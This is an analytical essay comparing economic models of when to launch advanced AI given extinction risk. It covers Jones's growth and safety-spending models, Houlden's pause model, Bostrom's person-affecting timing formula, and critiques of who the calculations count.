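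In the paper's preferred case, valuing a year of life at six years of consumption would raise the highest acceptable immediate risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. The paper's warning that AI must be almost perfectly safe therefore depends on valuing life far more highly than governments do. Someone might still want a higher value on the separate ground that extinction is much worse than the sum of individual deaths.

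Even with a γ of 1, the planner would also give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction from AI. Because consumption grows by 30 percent a year, this would put people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been.

### Growth without AI, and growth that comes late

Jones leaves ordinary growth out of his simpler model, so living standards never improve again after the AI is switched off. This makes running the AI for a long time look better than it should. Houlden allows 2 percent growth when the AI is off and also spreads the risk over time. For a planner with nearly log utility, the optimal running time then falls from 37 years to 15.

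In both of Jones's models, the case for using AI also depends on very fast growth. In the simpler model, 5 percent growth would not justify starting the AI at all if the yearly extinction risk were 1 percent. In the richer model, AI that doubled growth to 4 percent without lengthening lives would justify an extinction risk of only 2.5 percent when γ is 2.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that tasks AI cannot yet do will act as weak links, holding back growth until AI can do nearly all of them. He expects only a modest effect on growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Weak links could also expose a society to most of the risk before it sees much of the growth, because an attacker needs to break only one of them, for instance by using AI to hack a bank or a virology laboratory.

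### Nothing gets safer during a wait

Neither of Jones's models includes a rate of safety progress, which is their most important limitation for studying the length of delay. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can be lowered, and says that his calculations apply once no further reduction is possible.

Jones's richer model can still rule out some launch dates. In the running example, launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its value each year. If AI would bring 10 percent growth but would not extend lives, a planner with a γ of 2 would do better never to launch than to launch in the first 27 years. The risk has to fall to about 2.8 percent, not just 4.9 percent, because people get richer during the wait and have less to gain from AI. If AI would also halve mortality, the minimum wait is a little over five years.

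These are the shortest delays after which launching is at least as good as never launching. The best delay is longer in both cases, because the planner would gain nothing by launching then but would gain something by launching after another year of safety work.

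## Adding a pause and safety spending to the growth model

In April 2024 Tom Houlden extended Jones's simpler model so that the planner can wait before switching AI on, and waiting makes the AI less dangerous. Correcting the errors in Houlden's first table of optimal pauses greatly widens the range of assumptions under which his model supports a pause.

### Growth without AI

Houlden assumes 2 percent growth while AI is off, which weakens the case for running AI in two ways. A year of 10 percent growth with AI leaves people only about 8 percent richer than they would have been without it. Extinction is also a greater loss, because people would have kept getting richer without AI.

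With log utility (γ = 1), the planner should switch AI off when

**ln(c / c0) = (g − g0) / δ − 6 − g0 / ρ**

Here g0 is growth without AI, 6 is today's value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, and the other symbols are as in Jones's rule. If g0 is zero, the right side is 10 − 6 = 4 and the AI runs for 40 years, as in Jones's version. With 2 percent growth without AI and a discount rate of 5 percent, the right side falls to 1.6 and the AI runs for 16 years. Total extinction risk falls from 33 to 15 percent. AI's smaller growth advantage accounts for 20 years of the 24-year reduction.

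Discounting matters here, although it made no difference to Jones's stopping rule. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the right side is zero, so even a planner with log utility should never start the AI. Planners with a γ of 2 or 3, who ran it for a few years in Jones's version, now never start it either.

These results assume that AI brings 10 percent growth. Ordinary growth matters less if AI brings 30 percent, the figure Houlden uses when he adds a pause.

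### How the pause works

Houlden's planner chooses how long to pause and how long to run the AI afterwards. The AI would carry an extinction risk of 1 percent a year if it started today. During the pause, this risk falls by about 10 or 20 percent each year, so a five-year pause at the slower rate brings it down to 0.6 percent. It then stays at that level for as long as the AI runs. This is a risk per year of use, unlike the one-off launch risk in Binder's model.

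The planner would have the ordinary 2 percent future even without AI, so the pause affects only the extra welfare that AI brings. If G(t) is the extra welfare from having AI available after a pause of t years, the best pause maximises

e^(−ρt) · G(t)

The planner should keep waiting as long as G grows faster than the discount rate. Safety progress raises G, while ordinary growth lowers it because richer people gain less from AI. The model leaves out deaths that AI could prevent, so the only thing lost during a pause is faster growth.

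### The corrected results

In his original post, Houlden found no reason to pause at higher values of γ, but the code he posted with his correction of 14 August 2025 gives non-zero pauses that the old code missed. Solving the model again across all pause lengths shows that planners with a γ of 2 or 3 should often pause too. The figures below come from that new solution, not from Houlden's table.

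| γ | 4 percent discount rate, risk falls 10 percent a year | 4 percent, risk falls 20 percent | 2 percent, risk falls 10 percent | 2 percent, risk falls 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 19 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 15 | 11 |

*Best pause in years, if AI brings 30 percent growth.*

Risk aversion has much less effect on the length of the pause than it had on Jones's running times. Higher risk aversion (γ) makes AI less valuable, but the best length depends on how quickly that value rises during the pause. The discount rate matters more. Halving it from 4 to 2 percent lengthens the pause by 4 to 12 years.

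Some planners should still not pause. A planner with a γ of 3 and a 5 percent discount rate should start at once if risk falls by 10 percent a year. With a γ of 2 and a 4 percent discount rate, a pause is worthwhile only if risk falls by at least about 7 percent a year.

The benefit of pausing also depends heavily on the discount rate. With a γ of 2 and risk falling by 10 percent a year, the best pause makes AI about 9 percent more valuable to the planner at a 4 percent discount rate, and about 80 percent more valuable at 2 percent. At 4 percent, even a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk by 5 percent raises total welfare, but only by about 0.05 percent. Houlden's original post found such short pauses harmful except at low γ.

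A computer search can easily miss the best pause in this model. Suppose AI brings 10 percent growth instead of 30, γ is 2, the discount rate is 4 percent and risk falls by 10 percent a year. AI is then too dangerous to run at all today, and still will be after a two-year pause. A program that starts from no pause and tries slightly longer ones therefore finds no improvement and stops, even though the best pause is about 20 years.

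That is four times as long as the best pause with 30 percent growth. A planner who expects faster growth would therefore choose a much shorter pause, even if they place little value on extra consumption.

A pause can lower or raise the total risk that people face. With a γ of 2 and a 4 percent discount rate, a planner who starts at once runs the AI for 3.4 years at a total risk of 3.3 percent. After a five-year pause, the planner runs it for 4.7 years and the total risk falls to 2.8 percent. With log utility, a planner who does not pause runs the AI for 72 years and accepts a 51 percent risk of extinction. After a seven-year pause, the AI is half as dangerous per year, but the planner runs it for about 166 years and the total risk rises to 56 percent.

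### Population and repeated gambles

Houlden holds population constant. In Jones's richer model, the treatment of population moved harsimony's acceptable risk between 8 and 52 percent. In the running example, a planner who accepts 52 percent could launch today, while one who accepts 8 percent would have to wait at least 17 years, compared with about five under Jones's original assumptions. (These waits hold each cutoff fixed, although the cutoffs would fall somewhat as people got richer.)

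harsimony also tried making the value of population logarithmic, so that each doubling adds the same amount. The acceptable risk is then 36 percent, and it stays below 100 percent however fast the population grows.

Each of these cutoffs applies to a single decision, and harsimony warns that a society that used a fixed cutoff at every turning point would eventually destroy itself. Taking an 8 percent risk of extinction ten times gives a 57 percent chance of extinction overall. If developers launch a series of dangerous systems, the acceptable risk for each one has to shrink over time.

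### Spending money on safety

In Houlden's model, risk falls automatically during a pause, but he notes that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people also invest in safety research. Jones studies that investment in his 2025 paper on safety spending, which treats the arrival date of AI as fixed.

In his main case AI may cause extinction once, ten years from now, with a probability of 1 percent if nobody spends anything on safety. Until then a typical person divides each year's income between consumption and safety. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar is worth as much in extra safety as it would be in consumption:

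**s / (1 − s) = η · p · v**

The left side compares the share of income spent on safety, s, with the share left for consumption. On the right, η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more on safety, p is the risk that remains, and v is the value of future life, measured in years of current consumption.

Jones bases v on the $10 million value that US agencies place on a life, which is about 180 times average yearly consumption of $56,000. The ratio falls to about 120 because the danger is ten years away, when a 40-year-old will have fewer years left to lose. At the best level of spending it falls again, to 102, because people who have given up some consumption value each remaining dollar more highly. The right side is 0.275 × 0.0067 × 102, or about 0.19, so the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years.

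This result also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes that half the risk can never be removed, and that spending a total of one year's GDP would remove half of the rest. He has no data for either number, so he tries a wide range of values.

| Case | Best spending (percent of GDP a year) | Remaining risk (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 | 0.39 |
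| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| 5 years until the danger | 16.9 | 0.78 |
| 20 years until the danger | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5 | 0.56 |

These cases count only the interests of people alive today, except the last, which adds an equal number of future people, each with twice as much life to lose.

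Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen parameter values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent and everything else matched the main case, the best policy would be to spend nothing.

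Jones compares these amounts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. This shows that a rich country can bear losses of that size, but he grants that there is little reason to think the response to Covid was optimal.

### Buying safety with time or with money

In Jones's model, more time helps only by letting people spread safety spending over more years. A dollar reduces risk by the same amount whether it is spent over 5 years or 20. With 20 years to prepare instead of 5, people spend about 2 years' GDP in total instead of 0.85, but the remaining risk falls only from 0.78 to 0.62 percent.

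Houlden's and Jones's assumptions allow a rough comparison between safety spending and a pause. In Jones's main case, cutting the risk by a tenth takes about 32 percent of one year's GDP, or a little over 3 percent a year for a decade. In Houlden's model, a one-year pause can also cut the risk by a tenth. With 30 percent AI growth and a 4 percent discount rate, the growth lost to that pause is worth about 3.2 years of today's consumption to a planner with log utility, about a third of a year's consumption when γ is 2, and a sixth when γ is 3. Spending therefore gives up far less than pausing under log utility, about as much when γ is 2, and more when γ is 3.

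This comparison assumes that money can substitute for time. It may not, since some safety research has to happen in sequence or needs systems that do not exist yet. If a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk, optimal spending under Jones's rule would be zero. People would still be willing to give up a lot for safety, but they would have to do so by waiting. At Jones's value of life, avoiding one percentage point of risk is worth about 1.2 years of consumption. With a γ of 2, a one-year pause that cut launch risk by a tenth would then be worthwhile if launch risk were above about 3 percent.

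Extra spending may also make each year of waiting more productive. Suppose it doubled the yearly fall in risk from 10 to 20 percent. With a γ of 2 and a 4 percent discount rate, the best pause in Houlden's model would lengthen from five years to seven, because each year would reduce risk by more. At a 2 percent discount rate, it would shorten from 14 years to 11, because the planner was already willing to wait a long time and the research would finish sooner. Generous funding for safety research might therefore justify either a longer or a shorter pause, depending on the discount rate.

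## Waiting for safer AI while people die of other causes

In Houlden's model, the only thing lost during a pause is faster growth. Bostrom's 2026 models omit growth and include the deaths that occur before AI can prevent them. He considers only people alive today and looks for the launch date that gives them the longest, or best, remaining lives on average, though he does not claim that this person-affecting view is correct all things considered. In the running example, where launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, his main models put the best delay between about 7 and 11 years. Binder's planner, who cares only about humanity's long-run survival, would wait 38 years.

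Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease, which he prefers to some writers' comparison with Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack. The operation carries a much higher risk of death on the day, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health. Waiting makes sense if a more skilful surgeon will soon be available, though the patient may die first.

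Bostrom thinks developing advanced AI is like having risky surgery for a fatal illness, rather than playing Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will otherwise die within decades. But the average person has about 40 years left, so humanity can wait much longer for safer AI than a patient with a few months to live can wait for a better surgeon.

### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares launching today with never launching. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom rounds the average person's remaining life to 40 years. If a successful launch lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

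Launching today at risk p therefore gives (1 − p) × 1,400 expected years. This is more than 40 years if p is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 percent.

At a risk of 97 percent, everyone dies at once in 97 cases out of 100, but very long lives in the other three bring the average up to 42 years. A small chance of a very long life can therefore outweigh an ordinary lifespan when the outcomes are averaged. This does not mean that people should accept such a gamble, and Bostrom told a reader that saying they should would "risk being highly misleading". The model does not account for how the gains are distributed, and it counts the thousandth extra year of life as worth as much as the first.

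Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides. He has said that he picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy could rise even at high levels of risk. In the PDF of the paper, he writes that it is "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the forum version, he makes the weaker claim that this is "plausible".

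The 97 percent figure refers to human extinction. A misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, so Bostrom thinks an even higher probability of misalignment could be tolerable. He also suggests reading p more generally, as the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill.

### The timing formula

Suppose the planner can wait t years before launching. Each person faces a yearly hazard of death m0 (1/40) during the wait and m1 (1/1,400) after a successful launch. The average number of years a person has left is then

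E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p(t)) / m1

The first term is the average time a person lives before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow a success.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best date:

r·p + m1 = m0 · (1 − p)

The left side is the gain from one more year of waiting. Launch risk falls by r·p, and people also get the year itself, which adds only m1 because it is one year out of 1,400. The right side is the loss. A share m0 of people die during the year, and each of them misses a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. Solving for p gives the risk threshold, and the best delay follows from it:

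**p\* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)**

**t\* = ln(p0 / p\*) / r**

In the running example, the threshold is 0.0243 / 0.1304, or 18.6 percent, and launch risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. At that point another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, each losing an 81 percent chance of a very long life, which averages to a loss of about two percentage points across the population.

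| Years waited | Chance of surviving the wait (percent) | Launch risk (percent) | Chance of surviving both (percent) | Expected years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 700 |
| 5 | 88.2 | 29.5 | 62.2 | 875 |
| 9.4 | 79.1 | 18.6 | 64.4 | 910 |
| 20 | 60.7 | 6.1 | 57.0 | 813 |
| 38 | 38.7 | 0.9 | 38.3 | 561 |

A five-year wait already brings more than four-fifths of the possible gain. A launch in year 38, Binder's date, would be very safe, but about six in ten people alive today would have died before it.

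The formula has nearly the same form as Binder's h / (h + r), but uses the hazard of individual death instead of extinction. The threshold is much higher here because m0 is 25 times Binder's h. Adding his background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year to m0 would bring the best launch date forward by only about four months.

If risk falls by 10 percent a year, the planner should launch at once if today's risk is below 18.6 percent. The best delay is about eight months if today's risk is 20 percent, 14 years if it is 80 percent and 16 years if it is 99 percent. If today's risk is 5 percent, the lower of the two median answers in the survey of AI researchers, waiting is worthwhile only if safety research removes at least 37 percent of the remaining risk each year. If today's risk is 10 percent, the higher answer, the research has to remove at least 20 percent a year.

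### Why the best delay rises and then falls with safety progress

As in Binder's model, faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the best delay. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in launch risk (percent) | Risk threshold (percent) | Best delay (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 43.8 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 31.8 | 8.8 |
| 7.5 | 23.6 | 9.6 |
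| 10 | 18.6 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

If research progresses at 1 percent a year, the first year raises the chance of a successful launch from 50 to 50.5 percent, a relative gain of 1 percent. In the same year, 2.5 percent of people die. Waiting does more harm than good, so the planner launches at once, as it does for any rate of progress below about 2.3 percent a year.

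If the chance of failure falls by 10 percent each year, the first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, which easily outweighs that year's deaths from other causes. The planner keeps waiting until the yearly improvement is only just large enough to offset the yearly deaths.

Once research cuts the risk by more than about 7.5 percent a year, faster research shortens the wait. Doubling its speed nearly halves the risk the planner will accept at launch, so the risk has to halve almost one more time, but each halving takes half as long. At 90 percent a year, launch risk drops to 1 percent in less than two years, and there is little left to gain.

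Long waits therefore require both a high starting risk and slow progress. With a starting risk of 99 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best delay is 35.5 years. For a starting risk of 95 percent and the same rate of progress, Bostrom's table shows 14.3 years, but a reader noticed that his formula gives about 31.4 years. The table's other entries match the formula.

### Discounting

The delays so far treat a year of life in the distant future as worth as much as next year. With a pure time discount rate ρ, the threshold in Bostrom's model becomes

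**p\* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + ρ + r)**

One line of the derivation in his appendix has the wrong sign in an exponent, but the final formula is correct. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the threshold in the running example falls from 18.6 to 15.1 percent and the best delay rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. The best delay is 10.4 years at a rate of 1.5 percent and 12.5 years at 5 percent.

Discounting lengthens the delay because it shrinks the reward for success far more than the loss from an early death. At a 3 percent discount rate, 1,400 expected years after a launch are worth only about 33 years today, while an ordinary life with 40 expected years left is worth about 18. This reduces the value of success from 35 times that of carrying on without AI to less than twice.

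The now-or-never result changes much more. At a 3 percent discount rate, launching today is better than never launching only if the risk is below 44 percent, down from 97 percent. In the running example, never launching would be better than launching today, but launching in 11 years would be better than either.

Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. That is true when safety research makes good progress. But if a 50 percent risk falls by only 1 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. If the risk falls by 0.1 percent a year, the same discount rate raises the best delay from zero to 142 years. In the model, fewer than 3 percent of the people alive today would survive that long, so for them a 142-year delay is almost the same as never launching.

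### Better lives as well as longer ones

Superintelligence might also make life better. Let q be the number of times better a year of life is after a successful launch than before it. A success is then worth C = q / (m1 + ρ) years of ordinary life, after discounting. In these terms, Bostrom's threshold is

**p\* = (m0 + ρ − 1/C) / (m0 + ρ + r)**

If life after launch is twice as good and the discount rate is 3 percent, C is about 65 years. In the running example, the threshold rises to 24.7 percent and the best delay falls from 11.3 to 6.7 years.

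Each further improvement in life shortens the best delay by less. The best delay is 4.1 years if life becomes ten times as good, and it never falls below about 3.6 years. As C grows, 1/C approaches zero and the threshold approaches (m0 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ + r), which is 34.3 percent here. In this limit, the years before launch no longer matter to the planner, who only wants to maximise the chance of reaching the better life, with a penalty for getting there late. This is Binder's problem with mortality and impatience in place of the background extinction risk. Death and discounting together cause a yearly loss of 5.5 percent, so even when the future is infinitely good, it is worth waiting another year if that raises the chance of reaching it by more than 5.5 percent of its current level.

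Without discounting, doubling the quality of life shortens the best delay only from 9.4 to 9.2 years, because 1,400 years of life at ordinary quality already make up nearly all of the value at stake.

| Discount rate (percent) | Best delay if life is no better after launch (years) | Best delay if life is twice as good (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| 1.5 | 10.4 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 6.7 |
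| 5 | 12.5 | 5.7 |

Discounting lengthens the delay in one column and shortens it in the other. An impatient person cares less about gaining extra centuries, and so has less reason to rush. But an impatient person also dislikes waiting for a better life that would begin on launch day. Comparing the two effects in the formula shows that the second is stronger when

q > 1 + (m0 − m1) / r

In the running example, discounting shortens the wait if life after launch is more than 1.23 times as good as life before it. With safety progress of 1 percent a year, that threshold rises to 3.4. This explains why discounting can either shorten or lengthen the best delay in Bostrom's tables for a doubled quality of life. If an 80 percent risk falls by 10 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the best delay from 12.2 to 10.1 years. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year,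 the same change lengthens the delay from 21.9 to 31.4 years.

Bostrom has no data on how much better life would be, and uses factors of 2 and 10 as illustrations. People who are comfortable now might expect a smaller improvement than people who are poor or in pain, and so prefer to wait longer.

### Risk aversion over years of life

Bostrom models risk aversion with the utility function u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), where x is a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years. He cites studies by Bleichrodt and Pinto and by Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues on how people value longer lives. Estimates of the exponent, 1 − γ, typically range from 0.65 to 0.85, so γ lies between 0.15 and 0.35, a range that includes Bostrom's middle value of 0.26.

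The planner now maximises

p · u(years before launch) + (1 − p) · u(years before launch + years after it)

The best date has no simple formula, but a numerical search finds it easily. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the best delay in the running example rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. It is 7.7 years if γ is 0.15 and 9.0 years if γ is 0.35. Bostrom also tries an exponential utility function, which fits the evidence less well, and gets 7.4 years.

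Nobody has observed how people choose between lives lasting centuries. This matters less at a discount rate of 3 percent, which reduces even a 1,400-year life of doubled quality to about 65 quality-adjusted years. Lower discount rates require extrapolating much further from the evidence.

The model also applies risk aversion unevenly. Bostrom averages over ordinary deaths before he applies γ, so his planner is risk-averse about an AI catastrophe but risk-neutral about ordinary deaths before launch. Applying γ to each person's whole lifetime, including the risk of dying during the wait, would shorten the best delay from 8.4 to about 7.6 years.

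| Model (each row adds to the one above) | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching (percent) | Launch risk at the best date (percent) | Best delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97.1 | 18.6 | 9.4 |
| 3 percent discount rate | 44.2 | 15.1 | 11.3 |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72.1 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Risk aversion, γ = 0.26 | 61.1 | 20.6 | 8.4 |

*Results for the running example. The last three columns match Bostrom's published tables wherever he gives a figure.*

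The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching varies by more than 50 percentage points as the assumptions change, while the best delay varies by about five years. When waiting is an option, the total value of success matters less, and the best delay depends mainly on how fast the risk falls and how fast people die of other causes.

### The death rate is too high

A constant death rate m0 of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan for choosing between launching now and never launching. But it is about three times the current death rate, so it gives too many deaths for choosing a launch date.

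In the model, 21 percent of the people alive today, or about 1.7 billion, die during a 9.4-year wait. At the current death rate, the number would be closer to 600 million.

The timing formula still works when the death rate changes over time, as long as m0 is the average death rate at launch among people alive today. That rate is now a little under 0.8 percent and will rise as these people age. If it has reached 1 percent by the time of the decision, the threshold in the basic model falls from 18.6 to 8.0 percent and the best delay rises from 9.4 to about 17 years. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the best delay rises from 6.7 to about 10 years.

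This correction lengthens the optimal delay in the basic model more than discounting does, but the delay is still less than half of Binder's 38 years.

All of these models also assume that AI is ready to launch today.

### If rejuvenation is modest, late or scarce

Bostrom tests his assumption about rejuvenation by supposing that AI adds only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, perhaps because it cures some diseases without stopping ageing. In that case, launching now beats never launching only if the risk is below 33 percent, or below 67 percent if life also becomes twice as good.

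Bostrom applies this case only to the now-or-never choice. Putting different life expectancies into his timing formula shows how they affect the best delay in the running example (with m0 at his original value and no improvement in quality):

| Expected years left after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching (percent) | Best delay, no discounting (years) | Best delay, 3 percent discount rate (years) |
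|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33 | 19.5 | 21.5 |
| 100 | 60 | 13.9 | 15.9 |
| 200 | 80 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| 1,400 | 97 | 9.4 | 11.3 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 9.1 | 11.1 |

*The first column of results ignores discounting.*

The exact lifespan assumed, 1,400 years, makes little difference to the best delay. An unlimited lifespan shortens the delay by about three months, and a 200-year lifespan lengthens it by less than two years. But if AI adds only 20 years of life, the best delay roughly doubles.

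A better quality of life can make up for much of this. Suppose AI makes life twice as good but does not lengthen it. With a 3 percent discount rate, the best delay is then about 10 years, compared with 6.7 if AI also brings rejuvenation. Someone who doubts that AI will extend life but expects it to improve daily life a great deal would therefore still want a fairly early launch.

Rejuvenation may also come late, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Bostrom makes this point about systems just short of superintelligence, and the same obstacles could slow medicine after a launch. Suppose the death rate stays at m0 for 20 years after launch and only then falls to m1. Without discounting, the best delay hardly changes, rising from 9.4 to 9.5 years, because the same share of people die during those 20 years whenever they begin.

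With a 3 percent discount rate, the lag matters much more. The expected years after a successful launch are worth only about 23 years today, compared with 18 for an ordinary life without AI. Because launching adds so little, the planner should wait until the risk falls to about 7 percent, which takes 18.5 years instead of 11.3.

Medical progress without superintelligence would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom calculates that if researchers were about to cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than a 10-year wait does now. In the basic timing formula, a death rate of one-tenth of m0 throughout the wait would lengthen the best delay in the running example from 9.4 to 32 years. Bostrom considers such breakthroughs more plausible if advanced AI is still several decades away. One reader objected that he never estimates how likely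 these breakthroughs are, although they are an obvious alternative to taking the risk.

Another reader asked why everyone should expect to receive the treatment. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. If one person in ten got it and nobody else gained anything, the average would still rise from 40 to 176 years. Launching now would then give a higher average than never launching at any risk of extinction below 77 percent, even though nine people in ten would face that risk for no benefit. The best delay would be about 11.5 years.

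## Whose lives the calculation counts

Bostrom's timing formula gives one launch date for the whole world because it uses an average lifespan, but the best date varies a lot from person to person. He notes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

### Two people with different dates

A person with 10 years left to live, perhaps about 80 years old, has a yearly hazard of death, m0, of 1/10. For a person with 60 years left, perhaps about 20 years old, m0 is 1/60. The formula for the risk threshold, (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r), gives 48 percent for the older person and 13 percent for the younger one. In the running example, the older person should want to wait four months and the younger one 12.7 years.

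Illness has the same effect as age. Someone with one year left should accept any launch risk below about 90 percent.

The older person has more to lose from a compromise. Waiting for the younger person's date would halve the older person's expected remaining life, from about 700 years to 350, because they would have only a 28 percent chance of surviving until the launch. Launching on the older person's date would cut the younger person's expected life by about 28 percent, from 996 years to 720.

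Poverty matters because a poor person's life has more room to improve.

| Assumptions | 10 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, life no better after launch | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| 3 percent discount rate, life no better | 1.6 | 14.8 |
| 3 percent discount rate, life twice as good | 0.2 | 8.4 |
| 3 percent discount rate, life ten times as good | 0 | 5.3 |

*Best delay in years, in the running example.*

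If a successful launch would make a poor 20-year-old's life ten times better but leave a comfortable 20-year-old's life no better, the best launch dates for the two would be more than nine years apart.

Assuming that each person's death rate stays constant understates how much the old and young disagree, because few 20-year-olds die before 40. Human death rates are roughly 0.1 percent a year at age 30 and double about every eight years. With these rates and no discounting, the 80-year-old should want to wait a little over a year and the 20-year-old about 26 years.

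It therefore matters who makes the decision. Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group could find its own reasons to put off the launch. The model with more realistic death rates supports this, since a 20-year-old who took over the decision in 26 years would want to postpone the launch again. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay, but he is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

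### Priority for the worse-off

*Prioritarians* believe that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because badly off people have less to lose from it and more to gain. Those who are old or sick are also less able to wait for a safer launch.

Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average *remaining* years is much smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but according to Bostrom this does not eliminate it. Poor people therefore tend to have less time left to wait for advanced AI, which strengthens the prioritarian case for speed.

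He does not calculate the size of this effect, but the two people above give an idea of it. If half the population had 10 years left and half had 60, a planner who weighted everyone equally would wait 4.2 years. Doubling the weight on the older group would shorten the wait to 2.4 years. If only one person in ten belonged to the older group, the same change would shorten the wait from 11.1 years to 9.6.

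This assumes that old people are worse off than young people, which depends on how lifespan counts as an advantage. Bostrom considers four ways of counting it. If the people with the fewest *remaining* years are worst off, the old get priority and the delay gets shorter. If the people who have lived the fewest years *so far* are worst off, the young get priority, which favours a longer delay.

He uses an example to reject counting years lived so far. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and the only dose of medicine available would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it just for having lived fewer years.

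A third possibility is to count *total* lifespan, which gives the two patients equal claims. Bostrom expects people now around 80 in rich countries to have the shortest total lifespans there, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people ever will. This again favours the old and a shorter delay. In poor countries the effect is unclear, because many children die very young.

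These measures rank people by their prospects without AI. But a failed launch would kill children, who would then be a much worse-off group. A prioritarian could instead rank people by how long they actually live, for example by valuing each life at the square root of its total length. With equal numbers of 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds, and the same constant hazards as before, the best delay would then rise from 4.2 to about 4.7 years, so giving priority to the worse-off does not always favour speed.

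### The full-cup view

The fourth possibility is that a life is complete at about 70, so dying before then is bad but living much longer is not significantly better. Bostrom says this view would make the best delay significantly longer. Long lives would add little to the value of success, and young people would have the most at stake.

Most of the effect comes from removing old people from the calculation. In a strict version, where years after 70 have no value, an 80-year-old has nothing to gain or lose, so the planner considers only the 20-year-old's interests. The best delay for the two of them rises from 4.2 to 14.7 years, while the 20-year-old's own best delay rises only from 12.7 to 14.7.

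On the full-cup view, if AI would also double the quality of life, the 20-year-old's best delay falls from 12.5 years to about 9, because each year of waiting uses up one of the 50 years that still count, and they live it at the lower quality.

Bostrom rejects the full-cup view partly because he thinks its supporters confuse old age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often come with it. If superintelligence restored people's health and their friends also lived on, he sees no reason why extra years should stop being valuable at 70. This is a good reply to anyone who holds the view because old age is usually unpleasant, but it will not persuade someone who thinks a life can be complete even in good health.

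He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, and the people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live. This is good evidence that very old people value another year, even in poor health, but it provides little information about the value of another thousand years, which the timing model depends on.

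These arguments also do not refute the related "fair innings" view in medical ethics, according to which everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan and people who would otherwise miss out should get priority. Someone can hold this view and still agree that an 80-year-old would benefit greatly from more life.

### Consent and killing

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's model leaves out most of what people care about. He thinks that if an average person were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, they would reject the question rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. Telling such people that they are confused about their own interests would be a kind of paternalism.

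Häggström points out that some of Bostrom's results favour launching immediately even at a 95 percent risk. In the tables for a single launch date, this happens only when safety research makes no progress and there is no discounting. His objection does not depend on that extreme case, because the basic model favours launching at a risk of 18.6 percent in the running example.

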